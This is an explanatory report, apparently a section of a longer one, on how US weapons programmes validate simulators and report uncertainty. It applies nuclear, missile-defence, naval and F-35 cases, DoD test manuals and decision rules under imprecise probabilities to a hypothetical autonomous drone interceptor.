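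The interceptor's testers would have some advantages over the tank teams, though. They can run the weapon's actual software inside the simulator, so model-form error comes only from the simulated images, sensors and flight. They can also log the recognition margin in every live trial, while nobody had measured the stress in a tank. But in theory, a sound tank simulation should approach a definite answer as its mesh gets finer. An image generator has no such guarantee, because adding detail to a simulated picture may not bring it closer to what the camera would record.

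The NASA aircraft resembles an autonomous weapon more closely, because its controller adjusted itself in flight. But NASA gave the teams a complete list of uncertain parameters, and no one can write such a list for recognition software. Fixing one unknown at a time divides the width only among the unknowns on the list. If the interceptor's testers have not thought of sun glare, the calculation will assign it no share of the width, and they will use their live trials to study *m* and the discrepancy instead.

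## How have weapons programmes relied on simulation when live tests were few?

US officials face problems similar to the Sandia and NASA ones when they judge real weapons, but they have to act on their answers. They can't explode a warhead every year, fire a raid of missiles at a crewed ship, or fly fighters through a full network of enemy air defences. The table compares four programmes.

| Programme | What the testers simulate | Live evidence | Uncertainty reported | Decision |
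|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Stages of a nuclear explosion | Old underground tests and newer non-nuclear experiments | Ratio of margin to uncertainty | Whether to change a design or resume nuclear tests |
| Missile defence | Missile attacks on the whole defensive system | Flight tests, often fewer than planned | Public assessment in words only | Deploy new parts as soon as the technology allows |
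| Ship self-defence | Cruise missile raids on a ship | One planned live raid per threat for one ship | Detailed results classified | Deploy a new carrier before validating its simulator |
| F-35 fighter | Missions against dense air defences | Open-air flights | Classified | Begin full-rate production |

### Nuclear warheads

The United States began a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992. Its weapons laboratories then turned to simulation, which they check against records of earlier underground tests and against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In 2001 they began developing a common method for certifying warheads, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). According to a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency in charge of the stockpile endorsed QMU as its principal method.

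QMU sets a "gate" for each critical stage of the explosion, meaning a range of values that some quantity must reach for the weapon to work. In a two-stage warhead, for example, the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. Let *V* be the best estimate of that energy at the low end of its design range, and *T* the best estimate of the minimum needed. The margin *M* and the uncertainty *U* are

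$$M=V-T,\qquad U=U_1+U_2,$$

where *U*₁ is how far the real energy could fall below *V*, and *U*₂ is how far the real minimum could lie above *T*. If the ratio *M*/*U* is greater than 1, the lowest credible energy is still above the highest credible minimum.

The interceptor meets its limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters if its real mean margin is at least 3.29, so *T* is 3.29. *U*₂ is zero if the testers are sure of the bell curve. The testers' best estimate of the mean margin is 3.5, which could be 0.5 too high because they don't know *m* and another 0.5 because of the simulator's discrepancy. *M* is then 0.21 and *U* is 1, so the ratio is only 0.21. If a bench study established that *m* is 4, *M* would be 0.71 and *U* would be 0.5, so the ratio would be 1.4. Here a ratio above 1 means the upper end of the failure interval is below the limit.

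The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2008 evaluation for Congress, calls QMU sound and valuable but warns against relying on a few ratios. One reason is that the laboratories had not agreed on what *U* meant. Suppose that only the minimum energy is uncertain and that it follows a bell curve. If the ratio is exactly 1, the warhead has a 16% chance of failing the gate if *U* is one standard deviation, but only a 2.3% chance if *U* is two. The laboratories intended *U* to cover the whole range of possible values but acknowledged that it might not, so they wanted ratios well above 1.

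The evaluation also explains why the two kinds of uncertainty should stay separate. In one invented scenario, loose manufacturing causes 10% of devices to fail. In another, the devices are almost identical, but the designers do not know some material properties, so there is a 10% chance that every device fails. An analyst could describe the devices in either case as "90%" reliable. If a commander uses two devices, the chance that at least one works rises to 99% in the first scenario but stays at 90% in the second, and a *U* that adds the two kinds of uncertainty together would not show this difference.

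The National Research Council recommended that the laboratories explore a "probability of frequency" format. In the manufacturing scenario, they would report near certainty that 90% of devices work. In the other, they would report a 90% probability that all of them work and a 10% probability that none does. The interceptor's unknown *m* resembles the second scenario because every copy shares it. The evaluation adds that analysts can only bound the output when nobody can justify a probability distribution for an epistemic input.

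The simulators modelled some physics crudely, and even the largest computers could not run the best models in enough detail. Four adjustable parameters, which the laboratories called knobs, represented processes that nobody fully understood, and the designers set them to match past tests. The laboratories didn't estimate numerical errors separately, so they could attribute a mismatch with a test to the physics when it came from the computing. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method has similar difficulty separating parameters from discrepancy.

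QMU had a limited part in the yearly stockpile assessment. The laboratory directors report whether the stockpile is safe and reliable and whether nuclear testing needs to resume, and the secretaries of energy and defence then write to the president. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* found that the 2007 assessment applied QMU to only one performance measure per warhead. A Sandia representative described that laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized". *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* (Werner, 2023) described the stockpile programme's methods as mature and a model for the Pentagon, though the programme's 2022 strategy still aimed to make uncertainty analysis faster and more routine.

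Analysis of the W88 warhead, which had a small margin by design, led Los Alamos to make two design changes that it expected to increase the margin. The interceptor's designers could similarly increase its margin by making the software attack less readily, but this would let more hostile drones through. With *U* at 1, they would have to raise the mean margin from 3.5 to 4.29 for the ratio to reach 1.

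### Missile defence

The US missile defence system links interceptors, radars and satellites around the world. Flight tests can't cover every possible engagement, so the Missile Defense Agency also runs ground tests, which feed simulated attacks to real equipment and software. Pentagon policy requires testers to use accredited models when they assess a weapon's operational performance. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018) found that the agency had used many unaccredited models in these tests and had not told some decision makers about the models' limitations.

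The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had made a similar complaint every year since fiscal 2010, saying that the lack of accreditation limited its use of the simulations for quantitative evaluation. According to the agency's operational testers, only a small number of models remained unaccredited by August 2023, though GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

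Accreditation depends partly on flight tests, and the agency has repeatedly fallen behind schedule on them. GAO's later report *Missile Defense* found that the agency completed two of seven planned flight tests in fiscal 2019 and about a third of those planned each year from 2010 to 2019. Airforce Technology reported that it completed six of nine in fiscal 2022, and that five of the six met their objectives. These tests involved different equipment and aims, so pooling them would not give a valid success rate. Even six successes in six identical tests would leave a 95% upper bound of 39% on the failure probability.

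The flight tests also don't represent combat very well. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers fiscal 2025, notes that the agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate a new capability rather than reproduce operational conditions. In December 2024 a test on Guam destroyed a medium-range target. In June 2025 a new radar in the homeland defence system tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile, but the intercept was simulated. The models still had significant gaps. For example, the agency had not validated its models of intercept debris, and it had no accredited model of the Patriot air defence system.

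In its public assessment, DOT&E credits the homeland system with a demonstrated ability to stop "a small number" of missiles that use simple countermeasures, but gives no failure interval. The agency had been developing a detailed simulation of the whole system, but cut the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E concluded that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation.

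The agency deployed missile defences without waiting for that assessment. Since 2002 it has had special authority to deploy new capabilities as soon as the technology allows. Early deployment is easier to justify for missile defence than for the interceptor, because a wrong attack by the interceptor kills people who would have been safe without it. A missile defence that misses its target mostly leaves the city as exposed as it would have been with no defence, provided that nobody took extra risks because of it.

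Combat has supplied some of the missing evidence. The agency analysed how its systems performed in real engagements, including the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in 2025, and DOT&E called the analysis highly valuable. But DOT&E can't assess how Patriot has performed in Ukraine because it lacks access to the Army's data.

### Ship self-defence

A warship facing cruise missiles may use its guns, missiles and decoys within seconds of each other. The Navy measures success by the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that the ship defeats every missile in a raid. It estimates this probability with a test bed that links simulators of the ship's radars and weapons, the incoming missiles and the weather.

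Thomas and Dickinson (2015), in *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach*, describe the test plan for the amphibious assault ship USS *America*. The Navy would stage one live raid for each of four threats and simulate each raid 30 times. A pass-or-fail score gives only one result per raid, so they compared other measurements. A typical raid of two missiles yields two detection ranges and, if the ship fires four missiles in defence, four miss distances.

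They calculated the chance of detecting a simulator error as large as one standard deviation of the detection range. With 20 simulated runs per threat, the chance was between 49% and 79%. The lower figure applies if the two detection ranges in a raid are always the same, in which case the second adds no information. The reason why more simulation hardly helps is clear from the standard error of the difference between the live and simulated averages:

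$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{sim}}}}.$$

With four live raids and 80 simulated ones, this is 0.51σ. Unlimited simulation would reduce it only to 0.50σ and raise the chance of detecting the error from 49% to about 52%. Four more live raids would instead raise that chance to about 77%, but the Navy could not add any.

This is a weak validation test. Thomas and Dickinson proposed accepting the test bed's results as meaningful if the comparison found no significant difference, but acknowledged that this supports only a weak claim. A comparison with a 49% chance of detecting a large error will miss it about half the time. An error of that size in the interceptor's margin would multiply its failure probability at *m* = 3 by about 17.

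The simulator was still an important part of the evaluation. In its report on 2016, DOT&E described *America*'s defence against newer cruise missiles as undetermined until the test bed had run. According to DOT&E, the Navy finished that phase in January 2018. DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified report.

The Navy has had more trouble validating the simulator for the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*. It had intended to check the simulator's model of one of the carrier's radars against ten live firings from a test programme for *Zumwalt*-class destroyers. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* reports that the Navy then modified the destroyers' version of the radar, so the firings no longer represented the carrier's version. DOT&E warned that losing these data might prevent it from fully determining how well the carrier can defend itself.

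Validation also required live firings aboard the carrier itself. DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that unplanned maintenance prevented them in early 2025 and that the Navy had not rescheduled them. The Navy had first deployed the carrier in May 2023, earlier than the test plan had scheduled, and expects to finish the initial operational tests in fiscal 2027. DOT&E says it does not yet have enough data to determine whether the ship is operationally effective.

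Live firings may become harder to arrange. The Navy conducts the most dangerous ones with a remotely controlled former destroyer that is nearly 50 years old. In January 2026 GAO reported that workers had blown a hole in one of the ship's tanks while cleaning it with low-pressure water, and that the Navy had not decided how to replace the ship. GAO also describes a naval simulation that has cut the number of live tests by at least half. But that model took decades of steady funding and extensive data collection, so it is not an example of simulation making up for a lack of live data.

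### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment is a combat simulator with networked cockpits. Testers used it because they could not reproduce some missions in the open air, particularly those against many modern threats at once. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* says the simulator made an adequate test of the F-35 possible. That judgement is credible, but DOT&E was not disinterested because it had championed the simulator's development.

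The F-35 programme completed its initial operational tests in September 2023, after trials in the simulator. DOT&E's report followed in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the report supported that decision. The report is classified, so the public can't tell how much of the conclusion came from simulation, or what uncertainty the officials saw.

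The simulator's accreditation did not carry over to the next version of the aircraft's software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* explains that the simulator needs a matching aircraft model, which needs its own verification and validation. The programme started integrating that model in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited for operational testing in fiscal 2027. After that, it planned to fund only two more releases of the aircraft model during the initial contract for the current upgrade.

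The aircraft's software changed much faster than this. The programme planned three iterations of that version and needed at least thirteen. In fiscal 2025 the operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against it, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions.

### What changes with an autonomous weapon?

The strongest argument for simulating untested conditions comes from physics. Werner, who was DOT&E's chief scientist, argues that well-established physical laws combined with a limited number of live tests can give credible predictions outside the tested range. One example is a NASA wind tunnel, where engineers test small model aircraft and use an airflow simulation to scale the results up to full size. Werner accepts that combat may still prove such models wrong, just as observations near the speed of light exposed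 the limits of Newton's laws.

This argument applies to the interceptor's flight and, to some extent, to the heat an aircraft gives off. It doesn't apply to the recognition software, because no physical law predicts whether software that holds off from attacking over desert will also do so over snow.

An autonomous weapon's surroundings are also harder to list. The Navy divides cruise missile threats into six categories, so its testers can at least count the ones they have left out. Even lists of missiles go out of date, and DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the US produces targets and models to represent them. For the interceptor, six types of protected aircraft, four landscapes and five kinds of weather would already make 120 combinations. After one live trial without a failure in each, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability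 in any single combination would still be 95%.

In the ship tests, a large miss distance reveals a failure and its severity. But an interceptor that attacks an air ambulance may have a miss distance of zero, because its guidance and motor worked and only the choice of target was wrong. Testers who validate the simulator by comparing flight paths and miss distances have therefore not shown that it can predict wrong attacks. They also need to compare the recognition margins and validate the simulator separately for that use.

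Frequent software changes make all of this evidence go out of date sooner. The National Academies evaluation of QMU concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones, and recommended that they find ways to quantify closeness. Recognition software has no obvious measure of closeness. Retraining may alter millions of numbers in a neural network with little effect on its decisions, while a small change to one threshold may affect every encounter.

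Suppose the interceptor's testers have flown 88 live trials with an average margin of 3.5, which puts the upper end of the failure interval at the limit of 5 in 10,000. If an update might have lowered the mean margin by as much as 0.2, the upper end doubles to 10 in 10,000. Repeating the 88 trials for each of thirteen versions would take 1,144 trials.

A cheaper check is to run the old and new software on the same simulated encounters and measure how the margin changes. Any simulator error that affects both versions equally then cancels out. But the new version may be affected by something that did not affect the old one, such as an unrealistic texture in the simulated haze. To find out, the testers would need some new live trials in the conditions where the two versions differ most.

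They would also need enough people to review each version. Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts at DOT&E in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the cuts limit how closely the office can oversee weapons programmes, and that some staff now cover more programmes or work outside their expertise.

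## What do US military rules require testers to report?

Since December 2024, US testers who use a simulator in place of required live trials have had to estimate and report its uncertainty. The requirement comes from the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.102, which replaced three memos by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. It applies to operational tests, which examine a weapon under realistic conditions before officials decide whether to buy or field it. For the interceptor, the process would have four main steps:

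1. An operational test agency writes an accreditation plan, which states how much uncertainty in the simulator's results is acceptable for the intended use.
2. The simulator's managers write a validation plan. It lists the quantities they will compare with live data, the conditions they will vary and the number of live trials they need.
3. The testers fly the trials, compare them with the simulator and report the uncertainty.
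4. The agency decides whether to accredit the simulator. Only then do the testers make the runs that count as evidence, unless DOT&E waives this order for a programme it oversees.

### How much uncertainty is acceptable?

The manual sets no maximum. The test agency must choose one for each use at the beginning, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the results.

A tolerance that looks strict can still be too loose. Suppose a bench study establishes that the interceptor's *m* is 3.5. The weapon then meets its limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 only if the simulator overstates the average margin by no more than 0.21. If the plan allows an error of 0.5, which is only a seventh of the margin, the agency could accredit the simulator for a weapon that makes 13.5 wrong attacks in 10,000.

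The looser tolerance is also much cheaper to check. The manual asks for a power analysis, a calculation of how many trials the testers need to detect an error of a given size. Suppose that live margins have a standard deviation of 1 and the simulator is in fact accurate on average. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it overstates the margin by less than 0.21, the testers need

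$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.21}\right)^2\approx 140$$

live trials. With a tolerance of 0.5, they need only about 25. If they pair each live trial with a simulated copy and the two margins have a correlation of 0.9, the stricter tolerance takes about 28 trials. But if the simulator really overstates the margin by 0.1, which is within the tolerance, the unpaired number rises to about 510.

### "Statistical" and "non-statistical" uncertainty

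Validation reports must give quantitative estimates of both statistical and non-statistical uncertainty. The manual defines statistical uncertainty as the result of random effects and adds that more samples may reduce it. Non-statistical uncertainty comes from "unknown but constant errors" in a measurement or simulator, and more samples don't affect it.

These categories resemble aleatory and epistemic uncertainty but divide the interceptor's problems differently.

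| Source of uncertainty | Aleatory or epistemic | Category in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise that changes from frame to frame | Aleatory | Statistical |
| Error in the average margin because the testers flew only 30 trials | Epistemic | Statistical |
| A camera that always reads two degrees too warm | Epistemic | Non-statistical |
| A simulator error that is larger over snow than over desert | Epistemic | Unclear, because the error is not constant |

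The statistical category combines chance variation with the error from a small sample. Flying 120 trials instead of 30 halves the standard error of the average margin, from 0.18 to 0.09, but the margin still varies from encounter to encounter with a standard deviation of 1. The fourth row is more worrying because testers who look only for a constant error could average a small error over desert with a large one over snow.

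Still, requiring testers to estimate both kinds of uncertainty is valuable, because they then can't present the narrow range from a million simulated encounters as the whole uncertainty.

Testers don't have to report a failure interval, though. Suppose the simulator's margin could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. One team reports that the failure probability lies between 0.3 and 13.5 in 10,000. Another assumes that every error in that range is equally likely and reports the average, 3.75 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 0.29 for the simulator's error. Both estimates are quantitative, but only the second team's headline figure is below the limit. The manual does require reports to explain how significant the uncertainty is for the intended use, so a careful reviewer could send the second report back.

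The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, lets vehicle manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence for approving automated driving systems. Manufacturers must characterise the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, carry it through to the results, and aim to separate the aleatory part from the epistemic part. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving contain a very similar passage.

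The EU regulation doesn't set a maximum width either, but it requires manufacturers to add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty. For the interceptor, a possible error of 0.5 would raise the minimum simulated average margin from 3.29 to 3.79. This instruction is clearer than the Pentagon's because it specifies what testers should do with the uncertainty after estimating it.

### Fresh data and missing data

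Testers may not validate a simulator with data that they used to create, fit or train it. In the interceptor example, if the testers shift the simulated margins to match the average of 30 live ones, and then compare the simulator with the same 30, the average error will be zero even if the simulator is wrong in other ways.

The rule leaves fewer live trials for checking the simulator. If the testers use 20 of the 30 trials to correct it, ten remain. At 95% confidence, the simulator's average error could then be up to 0.52 worse than the average measured in those ten trials, compared with 0.30 if all 30 were available.

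The manual also tells testers to keep improving the simulator with new live data, in a cycle of predicting, testing and refining. Data used to refine the simulator cannot also validate the refined version, so that version needs fresh trials. If testers record the simulator's prediction before each trial, they can use the result to validate the version that made the prediction and then to build the next one. But they need further evidence to show that the validation also applies to the next version.

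Some conditions will have no live data. Testers are supposed to design their trials to keep these gaps small. Where gaps remain, they can examine how sensitive the results are to each input, compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it. They can also validate parts of the simulator separately, for example by testing the camera in a laboratory, if they also check the connections between the parts. The Department of Defense says that in some instances the absence of live data "may prevent the accreditation" of the simulator for those conditions.

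The word "may" gives the test agency a lot of discretion. Even when testers have no live data for comparison, they must estimate the uncertainty in the validation report. The manual allows them to use Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from educated guesses. A rough estimate is better than none, but raising the guess about the simulator's error over snow from 0.5 to 1 nearly quadruples the upper end of the interceptor's failure interval.

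### Additional rules for AI

A companion document, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024), covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and refers testers to Manual 5000.102 for validating simulators. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The manual would probably cover the interceptor's recognition software. If the interceptor's designers had trained its steering software by trial and error in a simulator, the manual would not cover that software until the Pentagon updated the manual.

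Test plans must consider conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds." These are limits on how the system should operate, and the manual doesn't require bounds on the failure probability. Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does when it leaves its expected range. For example, they could check whether the interceptor's crew realises that haze has become too thick for the camera.

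Testers must use an independent data set that developers may not see and that shares no examples with the data they used. It must also include unfamiliar kinds of examples, but some or all of its images can be synthetic. If the same program generates the training and test images and leaves out sun glare, the two sets could share no images and still both lack sun glare. The manual requires testers to state which data are real and which are synthetic, so a reader of the test plan could at least ask about such gaps.

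The performance measures named in the manual are a poor guide to wrong attacks. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of objects classified as hostile that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile objects that the software identifies. Suppose 99 of every 100 test images show a hostile drone and one shows a protected aircraft. Software that classified every object as hostile and attacked it would score 99% for accuracy and precision, and 100% for recall. Programmes can add measures suited to their mission, and the interceptor's testers would need to add the failure probability for protected aircraft.

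The rules also apply after fielding. Programmes need a plan for detecting changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. Testers have to help detect drift in the incoming data and support safeguards such as reverting to an earlier software version when a problem appears. These requirements suit a weapon whose failure interval may stop being valid after an update.

### Approval before fielding

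The manuals govern test evidence, while Directive 3000.09 specifies who must approve an autonomous weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for "urgent military need."

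According to the Department of Defense's summary of the directive's 2023 version, a weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The directive sets no maximum failure probability. If the weapon can't stay within its operating constraints, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service adds that a change to how the system operates, for example through machine learning, requires new testing.

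The interceptor might not need the senior review, because the 2023 directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. It could qualify if its crew can step in, but it would still need realistic testing. Whether or not it is exempt, no official would have to compare a failure interval with a limit unless the programme or its reviewers had set one.

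These requirements may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. Programmes that planned their tests around the 2023 version therefore need to check them against the latest text. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which could settle some of the questions that the manuals leave open.

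Outsiders can't easily tell what evidence satisfies the reviewers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

In June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would turn the review into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DOT&E would have to ensure that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries." The House committee's version was less specific, and the Arms Control Association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

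Two of the Senate provisions would produce useful data for estimating failure rates. One would require weapons to record how they select targets, and the other would require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. At *m* = 3.5, the interceptor has about 26 near misses (margins between 0 and 1) for every wrong attack. Near-miss reports would therefore reveal a falling margin much sooner than reports of wrong attacks alone.

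### Speed and independent testing

DOT&E has fewer people to apply these rules. Hegseth's order of May 2025 limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The cuts matter because the weapon's own programme does much of the work on its simulator. Under Manual 5000.102, the programme manager sets up the group that coordinates the simulation work and appoints its leader. The test agency provides one outside check by deciding whether to accredit the simulator. For weapons on its oversight list, DOT&E provides another by independently analysing the validation and the simulated results. A small staff may have time to confirm that a report includes an uncertainty estimate but not to check whether the estimate is sound.

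The Pentagon is trying to field more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, though the officials wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass legislation. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed weapons. If it gains its own power to buy weapons, it will also need a designated test agency to accredit the simulators.

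The administration argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, so the stated policy is to speed up adoption without abandoning evaluation. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." The argument is serious for a weapon like the interceptor, because hostile drones may kill people at an airfield without interceptors while testers fly another hundred trials, and the enemy may change its drones before the trials are over.

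In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing US troops. He warned that an adversary might trigger an accident by manipulating a weapon the military had fielded too quickly, and that other countries might then restrict US access to bases or airspace. He also questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time to analyse how changes to the directive might increase such risks.

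The need for speed is a better reason to fly fewer live trials than to report less about them. Once the interceptor's testers have a simulator and an estimate of its error, they can calculate both ends of the failure interval in an afternoon. An independent reviewer might need a few weeks to check their assumptions, but recalling a fleet after an interceptor has shot down an air ambulance would cause a much longer delay.

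## How should an official decide when the failure probability is an interval?

An official can begin by comparing the failure interval with the limit. The weapon passes if the upper end is below the limit and fails if the lower end is above it. The interceptor's limit is 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters. If the testers established that *m* is 4, the interceptor would pass even with a simulator discrepancy of up to 0.5, because the interval would run from 0.03 to 2.3 in 10,000. If an enemy used its countermeasure every time, the interceptor would fail, because the interval would run from 13.5 to about 230 in 10,000.

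The original interval, 0.3 to 13.5 in 10,000, contains the limit, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the failure probability is below it. The Sandia teams, who had a similar problem with their tanks, split between replacing them, keeping them and making no decision. An official who must choose has to put values on the possible results. Engineers often write the expected cost of an action as the cost of the action itself plus the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability, as *The Last Expectation* (2026), a paper on the value of measurements, does.

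The values that follow are invented. Suppose that a year of normal use at one airfield prevents damage worth 10 units. In that year protected aircraft come within the interceptor's reach 200 times, and each wrong attack costs 100 units. The official could instead restrict the interceptor to hours when the airspace is closed to civilian traffic. This prevents damage worth only 4 units, but the number of encounters falls to 20. If the failure probability *p* is the same in those hours, the three choices are worth

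$$V_{\text{field}}=10-20{,}000\,p,\qquad V_{\text{restrict}}=4-2{,}000\,p,\qquad V_{\text{withhold}}=0.$$

Fielding and withholding are equally good when *p* is 5 in 10,000, which is the interceptor's limit. Any limit on a failure probability implies a similar judgement about how bad a failure is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this judgement explicit for the release of AI models. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator then needs at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm occurs once in 100 uses, and at least 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000.

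### Every rule on the same numbers

| Action | Value if *p* is 3.2 in 100,000 | Value if *p* is 1.35 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 9.4 | −17.0 | 18.3 |
| Restrict | 3.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 9.4 |

Regret is how much less an action is worth than the best action for the same *p*. Restricting the interceptor has a regret of 5.4 units at the lowest *p*, where fielding is best, and fielding it has a regret of 18.3 units at the highest *p*, where restricted use is best.

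| Rule | What the official compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The worst value of each action | Restrict |
| Maximax | The best value of each action | Field |
| Hurwicz's rule | A weighted average of the best and worst values | Field if the weight on the best value exceeds about 0.77, otherwise restrict |
| Minimax regret | The largest regret of each action | Restrict |
| Interval dominance | The whole range of values of each action | Rule out withholding |
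| Maximality | The difference between two actions at each *p* | Rule out withholding |

Hurwicz's rule needs a weight α for the best case, and it favours fielding if

$$9.4\,\alpha-17.0\,(1-\alpha)\;>\;3.9\,\alpha+1.3\,(1-\alpha).$$

*Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (2013) interprets a similar weight as the probability that the remaining ignorance will be resolved in the decision maker's favour. An official who set that probability at 0.77 would be quite optimistic.

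Interval dominance rules out withholding because the worst value of restricted use, 1.3, is above the best value of withholding, 0. Maximality gives the same result here but can rule out more options. Suppose a fourth option is restricted use with an extra inspection that lowers its value by 0.5 and has no other effect. Its values run from 0.8 to 3.4, which overlaps the range for ordinary restricted use, so interval dominance keeps it. Maximality rules it out because it is 0.5 worse than ordinary restricted use at every *p*.

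*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows that the rules can disagree more than this, using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance keeps five of the bets and maximality keeps four. E-admissibility, which keeps only bets that are best for at least one probability in the range, keeps three. Maximax picks a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 either way, although no probability in the range makes that bet the best. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with chances of 20% and 80%, would be better because the expected payment is 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

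Troffaes doesn't recommend one rule for every purpose. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility leave several actions to choose from when knowledge is poor, and fewer as it improves. Maximin and maximax usually select a single action even in complete ignorance. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that decision theorists agree on rejecting an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. An official can call a choice among the remaining actions reasonable but can't claim that it is optimal.

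For the interceptor, only fielding and restricted use remain. Fielding is worth 6 − 18,000*p* more than restricted use, so it is better if *p* is below 3.3 in 10,000, or equivalently if the real mean margin is above 3.40. Over the whole interval, the difference runs from −18.3 to 5.4. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of statistical methods for policy choice, describes the same situation, where a policy's net benefit could be positive or negative and the data can't show whether to adopt it.

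The position of an interval therefore matters more than its width. An interval from 0.003 to 3 in 10,000 spans a factor of 1,000, yet fielding is the best choice throughout. An interval from 4 to 19 in 10,000 contains the original limit of 5, but restricted use is the best choice throughout. An interval from 3 to 4 in 10,000 is very narrow, but it doesn't settle the choice because fielding is best at 3 and restricted use is best at 4.

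### Which test is worth buying?

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a study could improve the decision. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formula for perfect information, which for the interceptor means learning *p* exactly before choosing an action *a*:

$$\text{EVPI}=E\Big[\max_a V_a(p)\Big]-\max_a E\big[V_a(p)\big].$$

If all values of *m* between 3 and 4 are equally likely, the average failure probability is 3.75 in 10,000. Restricted use is then worth 3.25 on average and fielding 2.50. An official who knew *p* would choose the better action each time and get 5.42 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth about 2.2 units a year for each airfield.

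No study of *m* can be worth more than this. *System Effects in Identifying Risk-Optimal Data Requirements for Digital Twins of Structures* (2023) points out that if perfect data would be worth less than the quoted price, nobody needs to analyse the imperfect data on offer, because they can't be worth more than perfect data.

A crude study can still be worth nearly as much as a perfect one. If a bench test revealed only whether *m* was above or below 3.5, the official would field the interceptor in the first case and restrict it in the second, and the test would be worth 2.1 units. Thirty live trials scored as pass or fail would be worth nothing. After 30 trials without a failure, the average failure probability would fall only from 3.75 to 3.71 in 10,000, still above 3.3, and any failure would raise it. The official would restrict the interceptor whatever the trials showed. (A failure might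 also make the official doubt the interval, a benefit that the calculation leaves out.)

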